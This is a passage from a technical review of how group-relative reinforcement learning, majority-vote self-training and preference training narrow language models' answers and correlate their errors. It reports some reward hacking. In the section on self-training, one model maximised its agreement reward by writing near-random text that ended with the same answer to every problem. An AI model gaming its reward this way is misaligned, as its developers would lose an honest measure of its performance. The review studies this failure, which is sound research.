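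For matching a distribution, an earlier method gets most of the way. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, studied models that can state a distribution correctly but not sample from it. Told to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters put a probability of 67.8 percent on heads. Scoring the whole group and giving every sample the same score teaches GRPO nothing, since subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. They therefore reward each sample with

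2 × (target share of its answer − share of the other samples that gave it).

This doubles the penalty for crowding, and the correct multiplier approaches 2 as groups grow. After training, the model's probability of heads was 4.1 percent. Arabi and colleagues calculate that subtracting the group mean still adds a slight push towards concentration, which can shift the result by at most 1.6 percentage points with their groups of 64. In Gao and colleagues' survey experiment, the same reward reached an error of 0.096 with four samples and 0.073 with eight, where it did about as well as Team-GRPO. With two samples, it gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO.

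Experiments with standard GRPO can also succeed without revealing the problem when the target is an even split. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spread its solutions to maths problems evenly over five languages, using groups of 16. Rewarding correct answers alone had made the model concentrate on Chinese in one set of problems and on Spanish in another. With an added reward for matching the even target, the model came very close to it. But an even target can't reveal the tournament, because no language has a lead to magnify. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that some runs nearly lost one of the languages. When all the samples in a group use the same language, they all get the same reward for variety, which disappears when the group average is subtracted, so nothing brings the missing language back.

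Researchers still use the standard update with these rewards. *Creative Priming* (2026), from November, trains baselines with DARLING and a similar diversity reward, using ordinary GRPO for both.

### Easy and hard questions

The tournament doesn't arise when the reward depends on one answer alone. That covers checking a maths answer against the solution, as well as scoring a forecast against the outcome. (A reward for agreeing with the group's own majority does depend on the group, but Gao and colleagues calculate that in this case the subtraction changes only the size of the step.)

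Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find a different problem with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. They leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick put these at 44 percent of groups of eight. Each remaining group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean reward, which GRPO uses as the baseline, is at least 0.125, even if the model gets the question right only once in a hundred attempts. In these mixed groups, the baseline is therefore too high on average for hard questions, which gives correct answers too little credit, and too low for easy ones, which gives wrong answers too small a penalty.

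If a model gets a question right 10 percent of the time, a correct answer should get an advantage of +0.9 and a wrong one −0.1, measured against that true rate. Yang and colleagues' formulas give averages of +0.79 and −0.17 in groups of eight that contain both correct and wrong answers. At a 90 percent success rate, a wrong answer gets −0.79 on average instead of −0.9, and a correct one gets +0.17 instead of +0.1.

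Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased once all groups are counted, which affects how their title should be read. In the hard example, including the groups that give no training signal brings the average advantage of a wrong answer to −0.09. This figure and the right answer's 0.79 are both seven-eighths of their true values, a harmless shrinkage that occurs in any group of eight. So the bias can't make the model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, whereas the tournament can make it prefer the majority's answer to a faithful spread of answers.

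The remedy compares a group's success rate with a running average of the model's recent performance. It strengthens the update for correct answers to questions that are harder than usual and for wrong answers to questions that are easier than usual, and weakens the other updates. This raised GRPO's average score on five maths benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The method tends to make answers longer, but the smaller model still reached 48.0 when the total amount of generated text was held equal.

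These gains are good evidence that extra emphasis on hard questions helps, but weaker evidence that the method works by removing a bias, since replacing the running average with a fixed threshold gave between 47.8 and 48.1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that, with standard-deviation normalization, the only correct answer in a group of 16 already gets 3.87 times the push of a correct answer in an evenly split group. If the model can reach the right answer by guessing, part of that push rewards luck, and extra emphasis risks rewarding it more. When Yang and colleagues tested a related danger by reversing the rewards on some hard questions, both methods did worse, but theirs kept a modest lead.

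## Reasoning models trained on their own majority vote

Training a model on problems without known answers requires a substitute for those answers. For Levy's forecasters, the substitute was market prices. For maths problems, one easily obtained substitute is the answer the model itself gives most often. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method based on this idea. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the answers.

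For each question, the training program samples 64 solutions from the model and treats the most common final answer as correct. It then keeps 32 of the solutions, gives a reward of 1 to those that reached that answer and 0 to the others, and updates the model with GRPO. In the next round, the vote is repeated with the updated model, so the answer key changes as the model does. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) still uses this reward rule and changes only which questions to train on.

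Here the majority vote is the target. Subtracting the group's average reward is still harmless with this reward, so any gains or failures come mainly from rewarding agreement.

### Gains without an answer key

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each of four sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of its individual answers that were right.

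| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC (83 easier competition problems) | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 29.1 | 27.7 |

On MATH-500, training on the majority vote worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. The method can also make a model more accurate than its initial majority votes. After a smaller model trained on the AMC problems, its individual answers were correct over 20 percentage points more often than the majority of 16 answers had been at the start. The model couldn't have achieved this by only learning to repeat its first votes. The votes improve as the model does, and what it learns from one question carries over to others.

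Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty, which suggests that something other than difficulty held it back. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training, not far below the limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. The model therefore probably failed many problems at first because it rambled without reaching a clear answer, and rewarding agreement teaches a model to give one.

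### Mostly correct rewards from a wrong vote

The method can work even when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of the problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer should get no reward, and it gets none if it differs from the answer that won the vote, even when that answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happened often because the model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of its answers.

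The 92 percent figure overstates how good the training signal is. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers share the same mistake, 5 are right, and the other 78 are wrong in different ways. Then 78 of the rewards are correct, because those 78 wrong answers earn no reward. But training makes only the shared mistake more likely, and it makes the right answer less likely.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a share f of the answers matches the vote, each matching answer gets an advantage of

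√((1 − f) / f).

This is 2.2 when f is 0.17 and 0.45 when f is 0.83, so GRPO reinforces each majority answer more strongly when the majority is smaller.

### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

A majority vote can pick a wrong answer because that answer is the model's most likely one. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this population-majority bias in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). A vote can also go wrong through bad luck, when the model's most likely answer is right but the sample favours another. They call the effect of such luck finite-rollout variation.

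To separate the two, they consider a question with only two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability ρ. The program takes an odd number of samples, m. The probability that the sample's majority differs from the model's likelier answer is then at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of a correct answer and the program takes 33 samples. The bound comes to about 0.07. Since the model's likelier answer is the wrong one, the vote picks the wrong answer at least 93 percent of the time. The exact figure is 99.2 percent.

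The table gives the exact probability that the vote is right in this and some other cases.

| Chance that one answer is right | 1 sample | 5 samples | 33 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.8% |

Taking more samples reduces the effect of chance on the majority vote. This makes the vote more accurate when each sample has a 55 percent chance of being correct, but less accurate when that chance is 30 percent, because the vote can then be right only by luck.

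Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, that answer wins comfortably when no single wrong answer comes up more than 17 percent of the time, and usually loses when one comes up 40 percent of the time. Success depends on how often the model errs and on whether its errors agree. The votes alone can't show whether a popular answer is right because, as Wang and colleagues note, a wrong answer with a decisive majority looks just as reliable as a right one.

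In tests on 30 combinations of model and question set, the standard method raised accuracy in 23 and lowered it in 4, once from 39.5 to 10.9 percent. In the other 3, training collapsed. Accuracy was measured at the end of training, which is a fair test because a user without an answer key can't tell when the model was at its best. In one of the collapses, a small model trained on AIME 2025, where its majority votes were nearly always wrong. Its samples came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero.

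### How right answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tracked three small models on each problem as they trained on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. They classified 21.6 percent of the problems as degraded and only 0.7 percent as newly learned. The models could solve another 44.5 percent from the start, and most of the rise in average accuracy came from solving these more consistently.

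The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the two categories have different criteria. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent, but it counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50 percent or more and falls by over 20 points. A problem that rises from 20 to 90 percent counts as neither. The total also depends heavily on Llama-3.2-3B, for which 53.8 percent of MATH-500 problems degraded, compared with 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

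Llama's reported accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its losses on individual problems. Given the average loss Lin and colleagues report on the problems where it got worse, its final accuracy could hardly have been above 45 percent. The 52.1 percent figure may come from an earlier point in training. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that averages hide losses, since its accuracy rose from 77.2 to 81.0 percent even though it got worse on nearly 14 percent of the problems.

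On many of the problems that a model ends up getting wrong, the right answer often wins the vote early in training. For Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58 percent of the early votes on such problems and almost none by the last third of training. At first, different answers win in different rounds, but each win makes the winning answer more likely and the others less likely, so a small lead grows. Once a wrong answer wins every vote, the right answer gets no reward when the model samples it. Eventually the model stops sampling the right answer and can no longer learn from it.

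Lin and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the period in which the right answer can still win the vote. They track it without an answer key by measuring the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one round to the next. On MATH-500, right answers made up 41.1 percent of Llama's samples while its flip rate was high and 3.3 percent after the rate fell.

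### Agreement without contact

The model produces each sampled solution without seeing the others, unlike Ben, who watches what Anita does. The program reinforces the solutions that match the majority answer, and the model drifts towards the answers it was already most likely to give.

Training on the majority vote needn't conflict with honesty at first. If a model reaches answer A 40 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent of the time, A is a reasonable single best answer. But the spread of a model's samples also indicates how sure it is, and training can raise A's share from 40 percent to nearly 100 without any new evidence. Anyone who uses agreement among the samples to measure confidence will then get an exaggerated figure, much as the division in GRPO pushes forecasters towards certainty.

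Longer training can produce something closer to herding. The reward is highest when every sample agrees, and the easiest way for samples to agree is to ignore the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the highest reward by answering "0" to every maths problem.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions, and tested it on others. For the first 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained on the correct answers. Then its reward jumped and its accuracy collapsed, because it had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with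 known answers to choose when.

This risk arises because a model trained on its own majority vote changes the vote with every update, whereas a forecaster trained against a market price can't move the price. The model also doesn't have to predict the vote's systematic errors in order to copy them, as a yes-man does with his manager's errors, because they are its own.

### How large a bonus for rare answers?

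One possible remedy is a bonus for unpopular answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards any information in the minority answers, and its method includes such a bonus. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang calculate how large the bonus has to be.

If an answer appears N times in a group of G, their bonus pays it an extra c × ln(G/N), where the developer chooses c. Consider a model that has nearly collapsed, so that a typical mixed group contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one dissenter. Each copy of the leading answer earns 1 + c ln(G/(G − 1)), and the dissenter earns c ln G. The dissenter earns more only if

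c > 1 / ln(G − 1).

With a smaller bonus, the leading answer keeps gaining until it has all the probability.

This threshold applies when the developer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, the division magnifies the reward for agreement but not the bonus. With one dissenter in a group of eight, the standard deviation of the agreement rewards is 0.33, so the division triples the advantage of agreeing and the bonus must be three times as large to offset it. The bonus can be somewhat smaller if the model's answers are still varied.

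| Group size | Bonus added before the division | Bonus added after, answers still varied | Bonus added after, model nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's leading answer was initially wrong for half of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps with groups of eight. Without a bonus, the model settled almost entirely on one answer for 66 to 79 percent of the problems that had been open at the start. Adding a bonus of 0.6, just above the threshold, before the division cut this share to 2 percent or less. Adding the same bonus after the division made little difference, and the share was still 62 to 77 percent.

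Preserving some probability for the right answer doesn't make it the most likely one. Hwang and Hwang prove that if a training rule treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities never changes. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40 percent and the right one 30. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to become equally likely. But the rule changes equally likely answers by the same amount, so the two would then stay equal. The proof covers only a single question. In a real model, questions share parameters, and in one of their experiments the most likely answer to some questions did change.

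On MATH-500, at least one of 32 samples was right for 71.0 percent of the problems when the model was trained with the bonus and 56.1 percent when it was trained without it. A user who asks only once would still do better with the model trained without the bonus, which was right 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for the model trained with it and 35.4 percent for the untrained one. Hwang and Hwang also had a separate model choose the best of 32 solutions. It chose a right answer 56.9 percent of the time with the bonus, 52.6 percent without it, and 60.3 percent when the solutions came from the untrained model, so on these problems a user with a good way of choosing among answers would have done better to skip the training.

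### Abstaining, protecting minorities and checking

Yan and colleagues' program rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes rare answers reached through unusually uncertain reasoning, on the grounds that wrong answers are easier to recognize than right ones.

With 32 votes per question, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 to 26.9 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for the standard method. The lead averaged 7.7 points over five question sets, but most of it came from Minerva, on which the standard method broke down. On the other four sets the lead averaged 2.8 points, and for a smaller model it averaged 1.6 points over all five. Abstaining addresses the weak majorities that GRPO reinforces most strongly, but not a mistake that 60 percent of the samples share.

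Lin and colleagues protect minority answers during the extinction window. While a question's winning answer keeps changing, their program reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a contested question settle on one answer, the program skips most further updates on that question. For Llama on MATH-500, this cut the share of problems that got worse, including milder declines, from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. Average accuracy over four question sets was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with the standard method, depending on the model. The small reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so it can prolong the contest without favouring the correct answer.

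Other methods use evidence from the model beyond the vote count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the model's confidence at each step. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from another version of the question or from a separate copy of the model, which makes it harder for the model to settle on a trivial answer. Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps already point towards their own final answer, since they found that correct solutions do this more consistently than wrong ones. A small Llama model trained this way solved 51.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.8 percent when trained with correct answers. All of these signals can still reward a wrong answer, because a model can be confident and consistent when it is mistaken.

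*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A language model acting as verifier turns the calculations in each solution into a short computer program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. Suppose 20 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 8 are right and the rest are scattered among other answers. If only the right ones pass the check and each then counts as three votes, the right answer wins by 24 to 20. Because the extra votes depend on whether a solution passes the check, they can overturn a wrong majority, which a bonus for rarity can't do.

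The gains over plain voting are modest and tend to be larger on harder problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 95.0 to 95.2 percent on the easiest MATH-500 problems, from 47.0 to 49.0 percent on the hardest, and from 15.8 to 20.8 percent on AIME 2024. A language model writes the checking program, so the program may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. The method also works only on questions whose answers a program can check, which rules out most forecasts and matters of judgement.

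## Chat models trained on preferences and held near a reference model

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. The training program uses these choices and also compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

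1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a question changes nothing, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. The rejected answer is only a yardstick, and the winner gets no credit for resembling it or for differing from it.

The program then trains the chat model to get high scores, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is usually the chat model as it was before this stage. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same goal but trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

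### What the penalty does

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y and π(y) for the probability under the model in training. The penalty is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, known as the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, multiplied by a number β that the developer chooses. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The program therefore maximizes

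average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The reference model cancels out, leaving

β log Z − β × average of log(π(y)/π*(y)).

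The first term is a constant. The second is another KL divergence, which vanishes only when π equals π*.

With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The reference model is a target made up of many answers, so staying near it preserves variety.

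### Is the model shading towards a prior?

For any two answers a and b, the formula implies

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

An honest forecaster's calculation has the same form. She starts with the odds she gave before seeing the evidence and adjusts them by how strongly the evidence favours one side. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. A model trained with a large β then resembles a forecaster who gives her evidence too little weight, as one protecting her reputation does. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the reward for "yes" is 0.85 higher than the reward for "no". The trained model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time if β is 1 and 60 percent of the time if β is 2.

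The forecaster who shades her report from 0.7 to 0.6 gives a milder forecast, but the model's 60 percent is only how often it answers "yes", and each answer is still a flat "yes" or "no". The reference model's probabilities also describe how likely it is to produce an answer, which may have little to do with how likely that answer is to be true.

A reward also need not be evidence. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out when an update of this kind is literally Bayesian. The differences in reward, divided by β, must equal the logarithms of real evidence ratios, all taken from one consistent probability model. Preference training doesn't ensure this. A rater's enjoyment of a flattering answer is not evidence that the answer is true. In that case a strong penalty may keep the model closer to its honest estimate, whereas the forecaster's shading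 always reduces accuracy.

### When raters like familiar text

The penalty preserves variety only if the reward doesn't itself favour the reference model's usual answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does. People find familiar text easier to read and tend to like it more, so raters may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

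r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y),

where a positive α means that raters favour text the reference model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives probabilities proportional to

π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The reference model's probabilities are now raised to a power above one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25, so that γ is 3. The table shows the best policy when all three answers earn the same reward, and when C earns half a point more than the others.

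| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equally good, no typicality bias | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Equally good, with typicality bias | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| C better, no typicality bias | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| C better, with typicality bias | 59% | 13% | 28% |

The bias breaks ties between equally good answers and can keep A in the lead even when C is better. Weakening the penalty makes the sharpening worse. When the answers are equally good, A's share rises from 66 percent at a β of 0.5 to 95 percent at a β of 0.1.

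To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measured typicality. (A base model is one that has learned only to predict text.)

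This is good evidence that α is positive, but poor evidence of its size. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and a conventional answer may really be more helpful. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 estimated from the average becomes 0.0057 in the formula. The sharpening could therefore be much weaker than the table suggests.

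### Similar answers from one model and from many

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind users make, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

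Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well for answers that people considered similarly good. A reward model that favours one of several equally good answers would break ties much as typicality bias does. But Jiang and colleagues did not trace the similarity of models' answers to preference training. They list shared training data, memorization and contamination by other models' output as possible causes.

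*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better baseline. Two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceed 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, so comparing against them makes a score of 0.8 look more remarkable than it is. In the original study, 61 percent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, though less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

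Schaeffer and colleagues still found strong concentration when they looked at content instead of embeddings. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent used a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The models may have narrowed human expression or simply reproduced it. Neither study has a usable human sample to show how many people would choose a river if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

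### What ten agents are worth

A client who combines several advisors' answers cares mainly about whether the advisors make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. They calculated the correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of copies over 50 questions. The average ρ was 0.70, where 1 means that both copies always fail on the same questions and 0 means that one copy's errors don't help predict the other's.

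If N advisors' errors all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their answers multiplies the variance by (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With independent advisors, it would be 1/N. The group is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent advisors, which for ten agents at 0.70 comes to about 1.4. However many agents join, the number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the experiment it stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from 5 agents to 40. The markets were right 66 to 70 percent of the time, no better than the 70 percent of a single agent working alone.

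To find the source of the correlation, Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after preference training with DPO. Two of the before-and-after pairs come from Tulu 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and one comes from a group at Princeton.

| | Error correlation | Worth of ten agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 1.7 → 1.2 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
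| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.64 | 3.8 → 1.5 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The Princeton pair shows the largest rise but is the weakest evidence. Before DPO, that model scored little better than chance, and a model that guesses makes uncorrelated errors. The Tulu pairs are more convincing, and the rise is similar at both sizes.

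All the agents in each comparison are copies of one model, so the correlation mostly measures how consistently that model answers. Suppose a model favours the right option on two-thirds of the questions and the wrong one on the rest, and gives its favoured answer 80 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 60 percent, and two independent copies have an error correlation of 0.33. If training raises the 80 percent to 95 without changing which options the model favours, accuracy rises to 65 percent and the correlation to 0.79. These changes are similar to those in the table, so this sharpening alone could explain most of the effect. In line with this, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered Llama's error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and its accuracy by only two points.

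Begin and colleagues did not measure whether preference training makes different models more alike. Their questions also limit the result. They come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text have probably all learned. Each question had only two options, so any two agents that got it wrong gave the same answer. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

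### Mixing model families

Using different models makes errors less correlated but doesn't eliminate the correlation. Begin and colleagues had four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.40, compared with 1.4 at 0.68.

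That figure assumes that all ten come from different families. Begin and colleagues put a mixture of Llama and Qwen agents at about 2.3, apparently by treating every pair as a mixed one. But in a group of five Llamas and five Qwens, 20 of the 45 pairs are two copies of the same model, and using the same-model correlations for those pairs gives about 1.9. Telling ten copies of one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, did about as well, raising their worth from 1.6 to 2.1 with no loss of accuracy.

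Stronger models and harder tests give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one of the three datasets and did worse than that member on the other two. The same calculation for human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. An error here means an answer that differs from the majority of 100 annotators, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

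In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. A client who picks the best model from each company may therefore get advice that is less independent than they expect.

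### Agreement without contact

Models' errors can be correlated without herding. The agents in Begin and colleagues' market could see the current price, so some of the 0.70 correlation may come from following it. But when copies of Llama answered alone, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) separates similarity from influence most clearly. It analyzes 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions requiring rough numerical estimates, all collected before the agents exchanged any messages. Each model had a typical error on each question, and its separate attempts varied independently around that error. These typical errors accounted for about 91 percent of the variation, and averaging can't remove them. A team of 30 copies of a model reduced error by only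 1.7 percent compared with a single agent.

Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.59 between single answers. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the variation in typical errors. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had errors 6.6 percent smaller than teams of copies of one model, but no mixed team beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that common training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce shared errors like these, though removing suspect answers made little difference.

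### Is preference training to blame?

The stage at which a model loses variety depends on its training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 through the same sequence of training stages. The Think version lost 62 percent of the base model's variety of meaning when it learned from example answers, which came from just two other models, and only 4 percent more during DPO. The Instruct version, which learned from broader examples, lost 38 percent at the first stage and 23 percent during DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

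Begin and colleagues' figures also suggest that DPO isn't the only cause. Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.36 before any fine-tuning. The smaller Tulu 3 model, which builds on it, had reached 0.56 before DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested Olmo models that the Allen Institute had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no penalty for moving away from a reference model. These kept 93 percent of the variety. Korbak and colleagues' warning about collapse applies to the best possible policy, and real training can stop far short of it. But these models were less reliable, solving 50 to 61 percent of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think.

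Some narrowing is harmless because it removes wrong answers. On one coding test, the removal of wrong programs accounted for over 90 percent of the narrowing. But on a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the narrowing remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers may also be more diverse than the human answers they should match.

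### Hidden knowledge or a shared habit?

Herding in the strict sense would require a model's answer to differ from its actual estimate. Models do seem able to give more varied answers than they usually do. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The title of a later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), describes the weakness that Arabi and colleagues found with coin tosses.

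A model can know that other answers exist without privately believing one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) looked for unspoken beliefs more directly. The researchers asked 15 models whether claims were true, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to answer the same question. Two models' answers both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, while their probes both accepted 9.1 percent. The models therefore contain some usable information that their answers don't express, although the probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

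Errors had a correlation of 0.28 between models' probes and 0.25 between their spoken answers. If the models were hiding different opinions behind a common answer, the probes' errors should have been less correlated than the answers' errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. Most of the agreement between models therefore looks like shared error rather than concealed disagreement.

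Accuracy also rose after preference training in all three of Begin and colleagues' pairs, which would be surprising if the training had suppressed many correct answers. It more clearly suppresses doubt, as training on a majority vote does. The average gain could still hide losses on particular questions, as it did for Lin and colleagues' models. To find them, a researcher could take questions that a model usually got right before preference training and now gets wrong, and check whether a probe still picks out the right answer.

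## AI advisors that see one another's answers

Models trained on much the same text often agree even when each answers alone. Seeing one another's answers makes them agree more, so an experiment has to separate this influence from the effect of similar training. Most such experiments do not change the models' training and vary only what the prompt shows them.

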